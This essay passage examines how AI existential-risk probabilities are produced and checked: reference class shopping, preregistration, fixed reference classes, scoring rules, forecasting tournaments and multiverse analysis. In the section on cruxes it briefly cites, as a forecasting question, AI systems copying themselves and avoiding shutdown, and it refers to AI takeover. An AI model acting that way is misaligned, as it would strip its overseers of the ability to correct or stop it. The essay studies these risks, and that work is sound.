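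The range of defensible estimates and the reported estimate's position in that range can partly replace the error rate. In the table, 0% means that the author reported the lowest defensible estimate, and 100% means the highest.

| Estimate | Lowest | Reported | Highest | Position on an ordinary scale | Position on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 1% | 5% | 40% | 10% | 44% |
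| Davidson | 1% | 8% | 18% | 41% | 72% |
| Froolow | 1.6% | 1.6% | 18.7% | 0% | 0% |
| METR | 5 h 20 min | 12 h | 12 h | 100% | 100% |

This is a much weaker test than a false positive rate. Carlsmith's estimate is near the bottom of his range or close to the middle, depending on the scale. The ends of the range also depend on which analyses someone accepts as defensible, and that choice is open to shopping too.

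An estimate at one end of the range doesn't show that anyone aimed for it. METR had chosen its logistic curve by March 2025, before Opus 4.6 existed, so it can't have chosen the curve for its effect on Opus 4.6. The alternatives also make less difference to most other systems. Froolow's 1.6% is harder to judge, because Froolow already had the survey answers when choosing how to average them. But Froolow also published the whole distribution, which someone hiding the higher figures would be unlikely to do.

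The incentives also differ. Nearly all psychologists who wanted to publish wanted a p-value below 5%. Someone worried about AI may want a high number, a sceptic may want a low one, and someone hoping to persuade both may prefer a few per cent. So flexible choices need not push AI estimates in one direction, and could even make the estimates agree.

Gelman and Loken's concern about choices that depend on the data applies to AI risk estimates better than the idea of p-hacking does. An analyst's choices may depend on the answer they expect. If they do, the calculation partly restates that expectation as a more precise number.

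### From wide spread to shopping

It is tempting to look at the first table and conclude that people who estimate AI risk shop for reference classes. Written out, the argument needs something like these premises:

1. Defensible choices can change an estimate of AI risk by a large factor.
2. The analyst can see roughly which way each choice will move the result.
3. The analyst expects or wants a particular result.
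4. The analyst would have chosen differently if the same choice had led to a different result.

The cases establish the first premise. The second is usually true, since analysts can tell without calculating that mammoths will give a higher number than asteroids. The third is plausible for most people who have thought about AI for years. Together, these three premises show that analysts have the opportunity, and perhaps a motive, to shop for a reference class. But the conclusion depends on the fourth premise, and the spread of the estimates is almost no evidence for or against it.

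Honest uncertainty would also produce a wide spread of estimates. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives January 2026 forecasts for the arrival of superintelligence from Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027. Kokotajlo's 10th to 90th percentile range ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's ran from 2028 to 2165. If one careful forecaster's range covers 168 years, two equally careful forecasters could easily have medians decades apart.

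Close agreement between estimates doesn't prove that the analysts were honest. Results from Kauk's 241 language models agreed much more closely than those from human researchers, probably in part because the models had been trained on the same text. If every analyst shopped for a reference class that gave a respectable 5%, their estimates would agree even more closely.

Choices that track what the analyst already believed would be better evidence of flexible analysis, and several authors have admitted to making some choices this way. Davidson sometimes judged his inputs by whether the resulting probability looked reasonable, and the AI 2027 team rejected a value for its growth curve partly because it looked too aggressive. Carlsmith deliberately made the different versions of his argument agree.

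These admissions are not equally damaging. Cotra raised her lifetime anchor partly because the lower figure didn't fit what AI systems could do by 2020, so she was using an observation to correct the model. Rejecting an input because it implies AGI by 2030 is more damaging, because the analyst is then using a forecast to adjust the model that was supposed to produce it.

If analysts recorded the result they expected before making an estimate, we could roughly test whether they had steered the estimate towards it. Suppose an estimate involves six choices, each of which either doubles the result or leaves it unchanged, and the 64 combinations give results from 1% to 64%. An analyst who expected 8% and chose at random would get exactly 8% in 20 of the 64 combinations, or 31% of the time, so one match would be weak evidence of steering. Three independent estimates would all match by chance only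 about 3% of the time. Even then, the analysts' intuitions and calculations might agree because both drew on the same knowledge.

I know of no such record for AI estimates.

The clearest examples of inputs that fit the analyst's position concern hazards other than AI. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a review of 66 sources, describes two teams that estimated the risk that research on flu viruses made more dangerous in the laboratory would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape control, yet their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. The low estimate came from Ron Fouchier, a virologist whose laboratory had made such viruses, and the high one from two critics of the research. Fouchier may have chosen numbers that protected his work,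 or he may have been willing to do the work because he sincerely thought it was that safe.

Martin Hellman's estimate of the risk of nuclear war is a clearer case, and counts as shopping by almost any definition. According to Beard and colleagues, Hellman openly chose his evidence so as not to seem "alarmist". This choice lowered his estimate.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

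In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore these probabilities because nobody can justify them. They don't accuse anyone of shopping for a reference class. In their view, a government that restricts what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, must give those people reasons they could not reasonably reject. A forecaster could try to supply such reasons in three ways, and Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail.

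One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases. They accept that no reference class is perfect, but say some are better than others. Car insurers using different records might get estimates 20% apart, which is close enough for insurance. Political crises are harder to estimate, and extinction from AI is harder still. They argue that animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

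A forecaster could also reason from a theory. Thousands of small asteroids have hit the Earth, and their sizes follow a pattern that scientists can extend to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Forecasters have no comparable physics for AI. Estimates based on the brain's computing power make much shakier assumptions and don't address loss of control.

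That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers too close to zero to see on the graph. The written explanations contained speculation anyone might offer, such as an AI that cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold. Track records aren't enough to decide whom to trust, because skill at predicting elections may not transfer to predicting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also calculate that it would take an impossible number of scored forecasts to expose someone who exaggerates rare risks.

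A review by Beard and colleagues supports part of this comparison. Every source in the review that discussed AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion. Beard and colleagues also rated each method informally, on a scale from very low to high.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness for policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
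| One person's judgment | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian networks, which model how causes depend on each other | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |

The methods behind most AI estimates are in the top three rows. But Beard and colleagues want better estimates rather than fewer, because governments have to choose between risks. They recommend structured discussion, in which experts explain outlying answers and then revise them. In *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, Seth Baum replied that rigorous methods are harder to use. Beard and colleagues accepted this but thought researchers could easily improve both rigor and ease of use. The 2022 tournament is a discouraging precedent for structured discussion, since months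 of paid debate changed few minds.

### Too high or too low

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be inflated. People often go into AI research because they believe AI will change the world, and then work among others who believe the same. In the AI safety community, a high estimate can signal commitment. Forecasting attracts people who already worry about existential risk, and there is little evidence to change their minds.

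These suspicions are reasonable, and the experts in the tournament were much more likely than the superforecasters to have attended effective altruism meetings. But selection can also lower experts' estimates, since people who consider AI extremely dangerous may refuse to build it. Those who do build it also have careers, and often shares, to protect.

Their argument about scoring is less convincing. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who says 0% and turns out to be wrong gets an infinite penalty, so it is safer to give a higher estimate. More generally, the usual rules reward reporting the mean of one's uncertain beliefs, although the median may be closer to what people consider their real opinion. Suppose a forecaster finds 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% equally believable. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is 3.4%. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the mean, for the same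 reason as the driver with the mixed-up cars, so the rule rewards reporting the right number.

Narayanan and Kapoor know of reasons to expect underestimates, but they find them less persuasive and leave them out because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom. That may be a fair rule for deciding on a ban, but it doesn't help estimate the size of the risk, and there are several reasons to think that estimates could be too low.

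Concern for reputation can push risk estimates down, as Hellman's case shows. When Manheim asked infectious disease experts about an outbreak that kills a billion people, they would not let him quote them, because even discussing it could damage their standing. Long lists of premises can also push estimates down, as Yudkowsky argued.

The historical record can also make risks look too low. If there is a 0.4% chance each year that an asteroid of a certain size hits the Earth, a century of records has a 67% chance of containing no impact, and a simple count would put the risk at zero. Counting near misses helps to correct this. The problem is worse for extinctions, because nobody is left to record them. Every civilisation that looks back finds that it has survived, however dangerous its past was. Beard and colleagues call this an anthropic shadow and note that most estimates ignore it.

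None of these biases has a known size, so listing more on one side doesn't show that the estimates are too high or too low overall.

### Deciding without a number

Governments still have to decide something. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, and a government values avoiding the catastrophe at $100 trillion. The programme is worth its cost if the risk is above

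$10 billion / (0.1 × $100 trillion) = 0.1%.

A government that turns the programme down is acting as if the risk were lower than that, unless it doubts the programme would work or has a better use for the money. The decision still depends on the probability, even if nobody discusses it.

This calculation also shows that disagreement about the risk matters only for measures whose threshold falls between the competing estimates. The tournament's superforecasters put the risk at 0.38% and its AI experts at 3%. Despite this eightfold gap, both groups should support the programme, because both estimates exceed its threshold. Both should oppose a hypothetical moratorium that would cost $10 trillion and halve the risk, because it would be justified only if the risk were above 20%.

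Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this view when they recommend policies that help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay asked why the policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor offer no such test, and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That is also a forecast about AI catastrophe, and it needs as much justification as the forecasts they reject. They remark that Lina Khan's 15% risk estimate is about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which puts their limit for optimism at roughly 0.015%.

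Another of their readers raised a problem for both sides. A government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, but a single probability of doom already includes a guess about what governments will do. If a forecaster says 1% because she expects strict regulation, her estimate is a poor argument against regulating.

Scott Alexander defends giving a number even when the evidence is thin. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), he notes that "unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%, and that someone planning around the answer needs to know which. He denies that giving a number implies more knowledge than the speaker has. A fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the 50% can ask.

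This is right about what a probability means, but the person using it often needs to ask how much new evidence would change it. After three heads in a row, a coin known to be fair still has a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. A coin of unknown bias also starts at 50% under a uniform prior, but three heads raise its chance to 80%. Two governments that both put AI risk at 2% should plan differently if one expects next year's evidence to change its estimate and the other doesn't.

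Alexander also says that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. Symmetry justifies that answer for the coin, because swapping the names of the two sides changes nothing. Destruction and survival aren't symmetric in this way, and splitting the question into more parts would give a different answer, as it did with the survival stories.

### Ranges instead of points

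Some philosophers conclude that when evidence is thin, a person's credence should be a set of probabilities, all of which the evidence permits, and that it is a mistake to pick one of them. Such credences are called imprecise.

Beard and colleagues describe a version from Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel, in which each piece of evidence is given separate levels of support for survival and extinction. Evidence that humans adapt well might give 30% support to surviving the next thousand years and 10% to extinction. The other 60% supports neither, so one could read this as a probability of extinction between 10% and 70%. A single figure of 25% for extinction would keep the same three-to-one ratio but hide how wide that range is.

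The statistician Peter Walley developed a way to calculate such ranges without choosing a single prior. Keep the number of imaginary cases fixed at *s*, but allow any split between events and non-events. If *n* real cases contain no events, the probability of an event in the next one lies between

0 and *s* / (*n* + *s*).

With *s* = 2, Freitas-Groff's seven threatening inventions give a range of 0 to 22%, and the longer list of 81 gives 0 to 2.4%. With *s* = 1, the upper limits fall to 12.5% and 1.2%. Using a range removes one fork, because the analyst no longer has to choose how to split the imaginary cases between successes and failures. The analyst must still choose *s* and decide which inventions count, and the second choice changes the upper limit about tenfold.

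Ranges also make decisions harder. The safety programme above was justified only if the risk exceeded 0.1%, a figure that lies inside all four ranges. A government that plans for the highest probability in the range would fund the programme, while one that insists on proof of danger would not, since the lower limit stays at zero until a catastrophe happens. Much of the argument between Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics is about which rule to follow, which no risk estimate can settle.

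The philosopher Adam Elga raised a more basic objection. Suppose someone's probability for an event is a range from 10% to 80%, and she is offered two bets, one after the other. The first costs her $10 if the event happens and pays $15 if it doesn't. The second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees her $5. But the first is a bad bet if the probability is above 60%, and the second is a bad bet if it is below 40%, so with her range she can refuse both and give up the guaranteed $5. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one.

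Defenders of imprecise credences can answer that she should consider the two bets together. Governments often can't do this, because different departments and parliaments make the decisions. One may reject a precaution because the risk could be tiny, and another may reject a plan to speed up useful AI because the risk could be large. This can happen even when adopting both policies would have been better than adopting neither, whatever the risk turned out to be.

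## Preregistration, fixed reference classes and scored forecasts

An analyst who reports a range instead of a single probability still has to decide which cases to count, and usually has a good idea of the answer each choice will give. Psychologists use preregistration to deal with the same problem. Before they collect any data, researchers post a dated plan on a public website, and they can't edit it afterwards. In the plan they write what they expect to find, how many people they will test, whose data they will exclude and how they will analyse the rest. Medical researchers started earlier. ClinicalTrials.gov, an American register of trials, opened in 2000 and now has over half a million entries, according to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026).

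### What preregistration has achieved

Preregistration works best in a stricter form called a registered report. A journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results, so researchers can publish even if their hypothesis fails. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 registered reports. The data supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

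Simple arithmetic suggests that the lower figure is more believable. Suppose half of psychologists' hypotheses are true, a study detects a true effect 80% of the time, and 5% of studies of false hypotheses give false positives. Then 42.5% of studies should have positive results. Even if every hypothesis were true, only 80% would. But the comparison may exaggerate the effect of registered reports, because researchers may choose them for hypotheses they already doubt. The evidence for preregistration without advance review is mixed, and comparisons have not always found fewer positive results in preregistered studies than in similar unregistered ones.

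One reason may be that researchers often depart from their plans. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 preregistered studies from the journal *Psychological Science*. The researchers had followed the plan exactly in two studies and disclosed every change in one. In the other 24, they had changed something without fully disclosing it, most often the analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding data (12). Claesen and colleagues left out another 11 plans because they were too hard to find or too vague to check. Six of those plans contained no statistical analysis. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, a smaller check, found that only 28% of papers followed the plan or disclosed every change.

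Changes to a plan can be sensible or trivial. One team, for example, tested 81 children instead of 80 and reported the mistake. But readers could discover the undisclosed changes only because the plans were public, and AI risk estimates rarely come with anything to check them against.

Vaccaro proposes extending preregistration to experiments that use AI systems in place of human volunteers. Such experiments are so cheap that a researcher can try hundreds of versions and report only one. To show how much the choice of version matters, Vaccaro tested whether language models' estimates shift towards a number they have just seen, as people's do. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, the results ranged from a strong shift towards the number to a strong shift away from it.

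Under the proposal, researchers would register the exact models, prompts and settings, and disclose how many prompts they had already tried. They could also register a set of versions and a rule for combining the results. This would suit Kauk's survey of language models, which used only one prompt. Without this registration, anyone repeating the survey with twenty prompts could publish whichever median was most striking.

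### What an AI risk estimate would have to fix

To preregister an estimate of AI risk, an analyst would have to settle at least seven things. The table uses Freitas-Groff's study to show what each might look like and why it matters.

| Choice | Possible entry in the plan | Effect in Freitas-Groff's study |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Every human dies | About 4% for extinction, 16% for takeover |
| Date | Within fifty years of the first superhuman AGI | A constant yearly risk counts about five times as much over fifty years as over ten |
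| Candidate classes | New species and past inventions only | Class averages range from 0.005% to 6.7% |
| Inclusion rule | Count an invention if someone warned in print, before its first use, that it could end humanity | 81 inventions give 0.61%, seven give 6.25% |
| Prior | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Beta(1, 1) nearly doubles the estimate for inventions |
| Weights | Half for each class | Weighting all five classes equally lowers the overall mean from 3.75% to 2.6% |
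| Method of combining | Arithmetic mean, keeping any zeros | The arithmetic mean is 116 times the geometric mean |

A plan that covers six of these can still leave the analyst most of their freedom. If it doesn't specify the type of average, for example, the analyst can choose between two results that differ by a factor of 116. One way to check a plan is to give it to two assistants who have never discussed it. If one calculates 0.61% and the other 6.25%, the inclusion rule is too loose.

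The analyst should also record the answer they expect. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether the method changed the analyst's view or only confirmed it.

### When the analyst already knows the answer

A psychologist who registers a plan doesn't yet know what the volunteers will do, but anyone estimating AI risk already knows that humans wiped out the mammoths and that gunpowder didn't wipe out humans. Someone who wants an answer of about 7% can therefore register new species as the only reference class, follow the plan exactly and get 6.69%. Preregistration would provide almost no protection against reference class shopping in this case.

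Researchers who work with existing data face a milder form of this problem. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* argues that preregistration can still help them. *Transparency in epidemiological analyses of cohort data* gives an example in which researchers using a large Norwegian study of families register their plan before opening the data and disclose what they already know from earlier work. Vaccaro points out that people who combine the results of published studies now commonly register their methods too, in databases such as PROSPERO, even though they can already read the studies.

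Preregistration helps more when more work remains between choosing a method and knowing its result. Someone reviewing eighty drug trials may know which ones favoured the drug, but can't work out the combined effect without calculating it. An AI analyst choosing between mammoths and asteroids as a reference class can tell without any calculation which gives the higher risk. The inclusion rule for inventions is a better candidate for preregistration, because nobody knows how many inventions will qualify until someone goes through the list. One person could write the rule and another could do the counting.

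Disclosure helps even when the answer is obvious. An analyst could write that she already thought the risk was about 5%, had read Freitas-Groff's table, and had tried two other reference classes first. Manheim did something like this when he described the leading question he had asked ChatGPT about the harms of past technologies.

Preregistration works best for evidence that doesn't exist yet. After Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need. He may have been right, but readers can't tell whether a less impressive system would have made him raise it. If he had written down in 2025 what an AI system would have to do to justify the cut, they could check. Vaccaro's template allows for plans like this. For instance, researchers can commit to giving an AI system 500 more tokens of context if its accuracy in a trial run is below 20%, and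 harder questions if it is above 90%.

### Classes fixed by the government

Another way to prevent shopping is to have someone else choose the reference class. British transport planners use such a system, based on Flyvbjerg's method for public works. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* tells them to adjust their estimates using data from past or similar projects. In 2004 the Department for Transport grouped together transport schemes with statistically similar risks of going over budget. A planner looks up the project's group and adds its listed percentage to the estimate.

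The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) explains how its consultants redrew the groups with more data. They combined bridges with tunnels because their cost overruns did not differ significantly (p = 0.40), and did not divide projects by budget because that made no significant difference either. Projects with longer schedules went further over budget, but the pattern was no longer significant once the consultants allowed for project type. They also advised using international data wherever Britain had fewer than twenty projects.

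| Type of project | British projects | Average overrun | Projects worldwide | Average overrun | Class recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 202 | 20% | 977 | 22% | British |
| Rail | 18 | 39% | 355 | 30% | Worldwide |
| Bridges and tunnels | 6 | 60% | 117 | 28% | Worldwide |

These rules also depend on choices that could have been made differently. With a minimum of five projects instead of twenty, the forecast for a £100 million bridge would rise from £128 million to £160 million. The difference between British and foreign bridges and tunnels was not significant (p = 0.09), but a test with only six British projects could easily miss a real difference. For roads, one test found no significant difference between British and foreign cost overruns, while three others found a clear one. The consultants recommended the British class, a choice that makes little difference to the average.

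The rules are still useful because the people who wrote them were not trying to get a particular bridge approved. A planner who dislikes the answer can't switch to a different minimum or test. But planners can still manipulate the result, for example by starting from a lower estimate if they know that officials will add 30%.

Costs have become easier to predict since the British government introduced the method. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that 39 large British transport projects approved after 2003 went over budget by 5% on average. An earlier study of 50 large public projects had found an average of 38%. Park also compared the British projects with 68 American ones planned without the method. Britain aimed to keep 50% of its projects within budget and managed 62%, while the United States aimed for 70% and managed 53%.

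A smaller overrun can come from a larger budget rather than a cheaper project. A road that costs £138 million is 38% over a budget of £100 million, but only 5% over a budget of £131 million. The method is supposed to produce larger budgets, which reflect the cost more accurately. But forecasts for individual projects remained poor, with results ranging from 58% under budget to 176% over. Buehler and colleagues had found much the same with students' assignments, where using past records removed the bias but left most of the error.

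The comparison with earlier projects is also rough. The older study covered other kinds of public works, and Park could include only projects finished by 2019, which leaves out cancelled ones and some of the slowest.

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles on the method and found mostly favourable but mixed results. The method improved cost forecasts for 420 Turkish public buildings but not for a large Danish project. In a study of 57 hydroelectric projects financed by the World Bank, it would have stopped some bad projects but also some good ones. In one comparison, it beat other methods only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one.

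Cantarelli and colleagues also discuss fusion power stations, a case closer to AGI. Nobody has built one, so some forecasters recommend comparing them with other projects that were similarly new and complicated. This comparison is reasonable for estimating costs, because every large project has a budget and a final cost. But there is no comparable record of how often new technologies with goals of their own have disempowered their makers.

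Freitas-Groff's list of 81 threatening inventions would meet the British minimum of twenty cases. But none of them caused extinction, so weapons and engineered viruses have identical records, and no statistical test could show whether they belong in the same class.

### Choosing the class by statistical fit

In 2009 the American legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed using data to choose the reference class. His example was Charles Shonubi, whom customs officers caught smuggling heroin into New York. Shonubi's sentence depended partly on how much heroin he had carried on seven earlier trips, which nobody had weighed. The prosecution estimated this from the amounts found on other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport. But Shonubi also belonged to many other classes, including smugglers at all airports and, because of his job, toll collectors.

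Cheng argued that choosing a reference class is a form of model selection, for which statisticians already have methods. One is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*.

Here *k* is the number of rates the model has to estimate and *L* is the probability of the observed data if those rates are correct. A lower score is better. Dividing the data into smaller classes never worsens the fit, but each extra rate adds two points to the score, so a division lowers the score only if it improves the fit enough to offset those points.

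Suppose an insurer has records for 1,000 drivers, half of them under 25. Fifty of the younger drivers and ten of the older ones had an accident last year. Half of each age group drives red cars, and red cars were involved in 26 of the younger drivers' 50 accidents and 5 of the older drivers' 10.

| How the insurer divides the drivers | Rates to estimate | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 455.9 |
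| By age | 2 | 427.1 |
| By age and colour of car | 4 | 431.0 |

AIC favours dividing by age and ignoring colour. Lawyers could still argue about which divisions to test, but Cheng thought a court only needed to compare the classes the two sides proposed. This would make shopping harder, because each side would have to show that its class predicted the known cases better than the other side's.

The method fails when no case has had the outcome in question. If none of the 1,000 drivers had ever had an accident, the best estimate of every rate would be zero, and every model would fit perfectly, with ln *L* = 0 and AIC = 2*k*. The insurer would therefore put everyone in one class, which has the smallest *k*, and conclude that nobody could ever have an accident. The method would likewise put all past inventions in one class and conclude that no invention could ever cause human extinction.

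Including animal extinctions provides some outcomes, but these still can't show whether AGI belongs with new species or with inventions. We could use AIC to test whether large mammals and birds need separate extinction rates, but using it to classify AGI would require AGIs whose effects we had already observed.

### What scored forecasts show

Forecasters can use any method they like if someone later scores their forecasts. Under the Brier score, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens, a forecast of 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 and a forecast of 20% gets 0.64. A forecaster who shops for a convenient reference class should do worse over time, however they justify it.

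The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included short-range questions partly for this reason. The Forecasting Research Institute later scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and experts had both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and superforecasters made the larger error. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. One of these outcomes was AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%.

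But across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had little connection with how likely they thought extinction was. So neither the sceptics nor the worried participants can use the scores to dismiss the other side.

Newer forecasts have also tended to underestimate AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion in July. Todd himself expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year,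 but the best score was 94% by September.

This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress, but it provides fewer independent tests than it seems to. When AI improves faster than expected, forecasts of revenue, mathematics and programming tend to be wrong together. Someone who correctly predicts how fast AI will improve can also still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

Scores can help settle a dispute only if the two sides make different forecasts. If both sides give an event a 70% chance, its occurrence can't show which side was right. Morris (2023) reported in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that experts and superforecasters agreed on many of the tournament's short-range questions but disagreed strongly about existential risk.

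Questions precise enough to score may also fail to measure what matters. Forecasters on the site Metaculus, for example, gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little, because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams.

### Catching someone who exaggerates rare risks

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scores can't expose a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports them exactly, and the other does the same but never reports less than 1%.

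Write ε for this floor, so ε = 0.01. The two forecasters' methods differ on only a fraction ε of questions. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the better forecaster's advantage on those questions is roughly ε. Averaged over all questions, it is roughly ε<sup>2</sup>, or 0.0001. Luck changes a forecaster's average score over *N* questions by about

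√(0.1 / *N*).

*N* has to be around 1/ε<sup>4</sup>, or a hundred million, for luck to be much smaller than the advantage. Under the Brier score, the advantage is only about ε<sup>3</sup>, so *N* has to be around 1/ε<sup>6</sup>, or a trillion.

These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so one may get luckier questions than the other. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and the same kind of calculation would give about 100,000 questions under either score. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough.

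A large exaggeration is even easier to catch. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. If the forecasts were right, about three of the events would happen, and there would be only a 5% chance of none happening. So 300 questions could expose this forecaster, but it would take about 30,000 to expose one who gave such events a 1 in 10,000 chance.

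Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore too pessimistic about rare events in general, but less so about extinction from AI. Someone could give sensible odds on 300 plane crashes, earthquakes and bank failures and still exaggerate the danger of AI. To rule this out, we would need hundreds of events similar to an AI takeover, and people would disagree about which events were similar.

Nobody can score the extinction forecasts in time to be useful, so the tournament rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. This method, called reciprocal scoring, has worked about as well as ordinary scoring in some tests, such as predicting the effects of Covid policies. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that it may work badly in future tournaments on AI. Participants now know the published medians, and staying close to those medians may be the easiest way to predict other people's answers.

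### Looking for questions that would change people's minds

The Forecasting Research Institute also looked for evidence that would change people's minds about AI risk, in a follow-up with eleven worried participants and eleven sceptics. The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Participants read background material, argued online and by video, and proposed questions that would mostly have answers by 2030. For each question, they estimated how much the answer would change their view of the risk from AI before 2100.

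This avoids the main problem with preregistering a reference class, because the participants committed themselves before anyone could know the answers. One of the strongest cruxes, or questions on which the dispute depended, was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would make them more worried. The worried group said years of progress without one would somewhat reassure them.

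Otherwise, the two groups' best questions were mostly different. The worried group's were about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the right goals, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that did harm while seeking power. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects, which take up much of the public debate, were not strong cruxes for either group.

Even one of the best cruxes would probably settle very little. Rosenberg and colleagues expected it to close the gap between a typical pair of participants by about 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points, or roughly 5%. This is partly because a consistent estimate already averages over the possible outcomes. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 20% and would move to 30% if a dangerous ability appeared by 2030 and to 15% if it didn't. To be consistent, they must give the ability a one in three chance of appearing,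 since a third of 30% plus two-thirds of 15% is 20%. If a sceptic also gives it one in three, both should expect the gap between them to stay the same on average. If the sceptic gives it only 10%, the sceptic should expect the worried person's estimate to fall to 16.5% on average.

The discussions changed the forecasts little. The worried group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and many participants said the project's arguments were not the reason for their changes. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the forecasts moved so little, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely, with both medians close to 90% for an AI that outperforms people at more than 95% of economically valuable mental work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI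 to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450.

Much of this disagreement came from the choice of reference class. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Neither group had found a question for 2030 that would do much to show which starting point was better. One of the more informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

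## Reporting every defensible estimate through multiverse analysis

The worried forecasters and the sceptics started from different reference classes, so any single estimate would have used a class that one side rejected. A multiverse analysis instead reports the estimate from every defensible combination of choices, so readers can see which choices affect the estimate most.

### How the method works

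The psychologist Sara Steegen and colleagues named the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016), which reanalysed work by Durante and colleagues on the menstrual cycle and women's attitudes. In a survey of 275 women, Durante and colleagues found that fertile single women were less religious than other single women, while fertile women in relationships were more religious than other women in relationships. The p-value was 1.2%.

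Steegen and colleagues counted five choices in getting from the questionnaires to that result. There were five ways to define the fertile days, two ways to predict a woman's next period, three ways to decide who was single, three rules about irregular cycles and two rules about women who were unsure of their dates. Where they could, they took the options from Durante's own papers. The options make 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, but 60 of these combined incompatible options. Of the remaining 120, only seven gave a p-value below 0.05.

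A second survey, of 502 women, gave less clear results. Between 42% and 57% of the 210 combinations were significant for religiosity, social attitudes, voting and donations. For religiosity and social attitudes, much of the variation came from one ambiguous answer on the questionnaire, "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or a woman in a relationship. The multiverse analysis therefore also revealed a flaw that later researchers could fix with a clearer question, which would leave 70 combinations.

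If Durante and colleagues had preregistered their plan, readers would have known that the data hadn't influenced it, but not that 113 of the 120 combinations gave a non-significant result.

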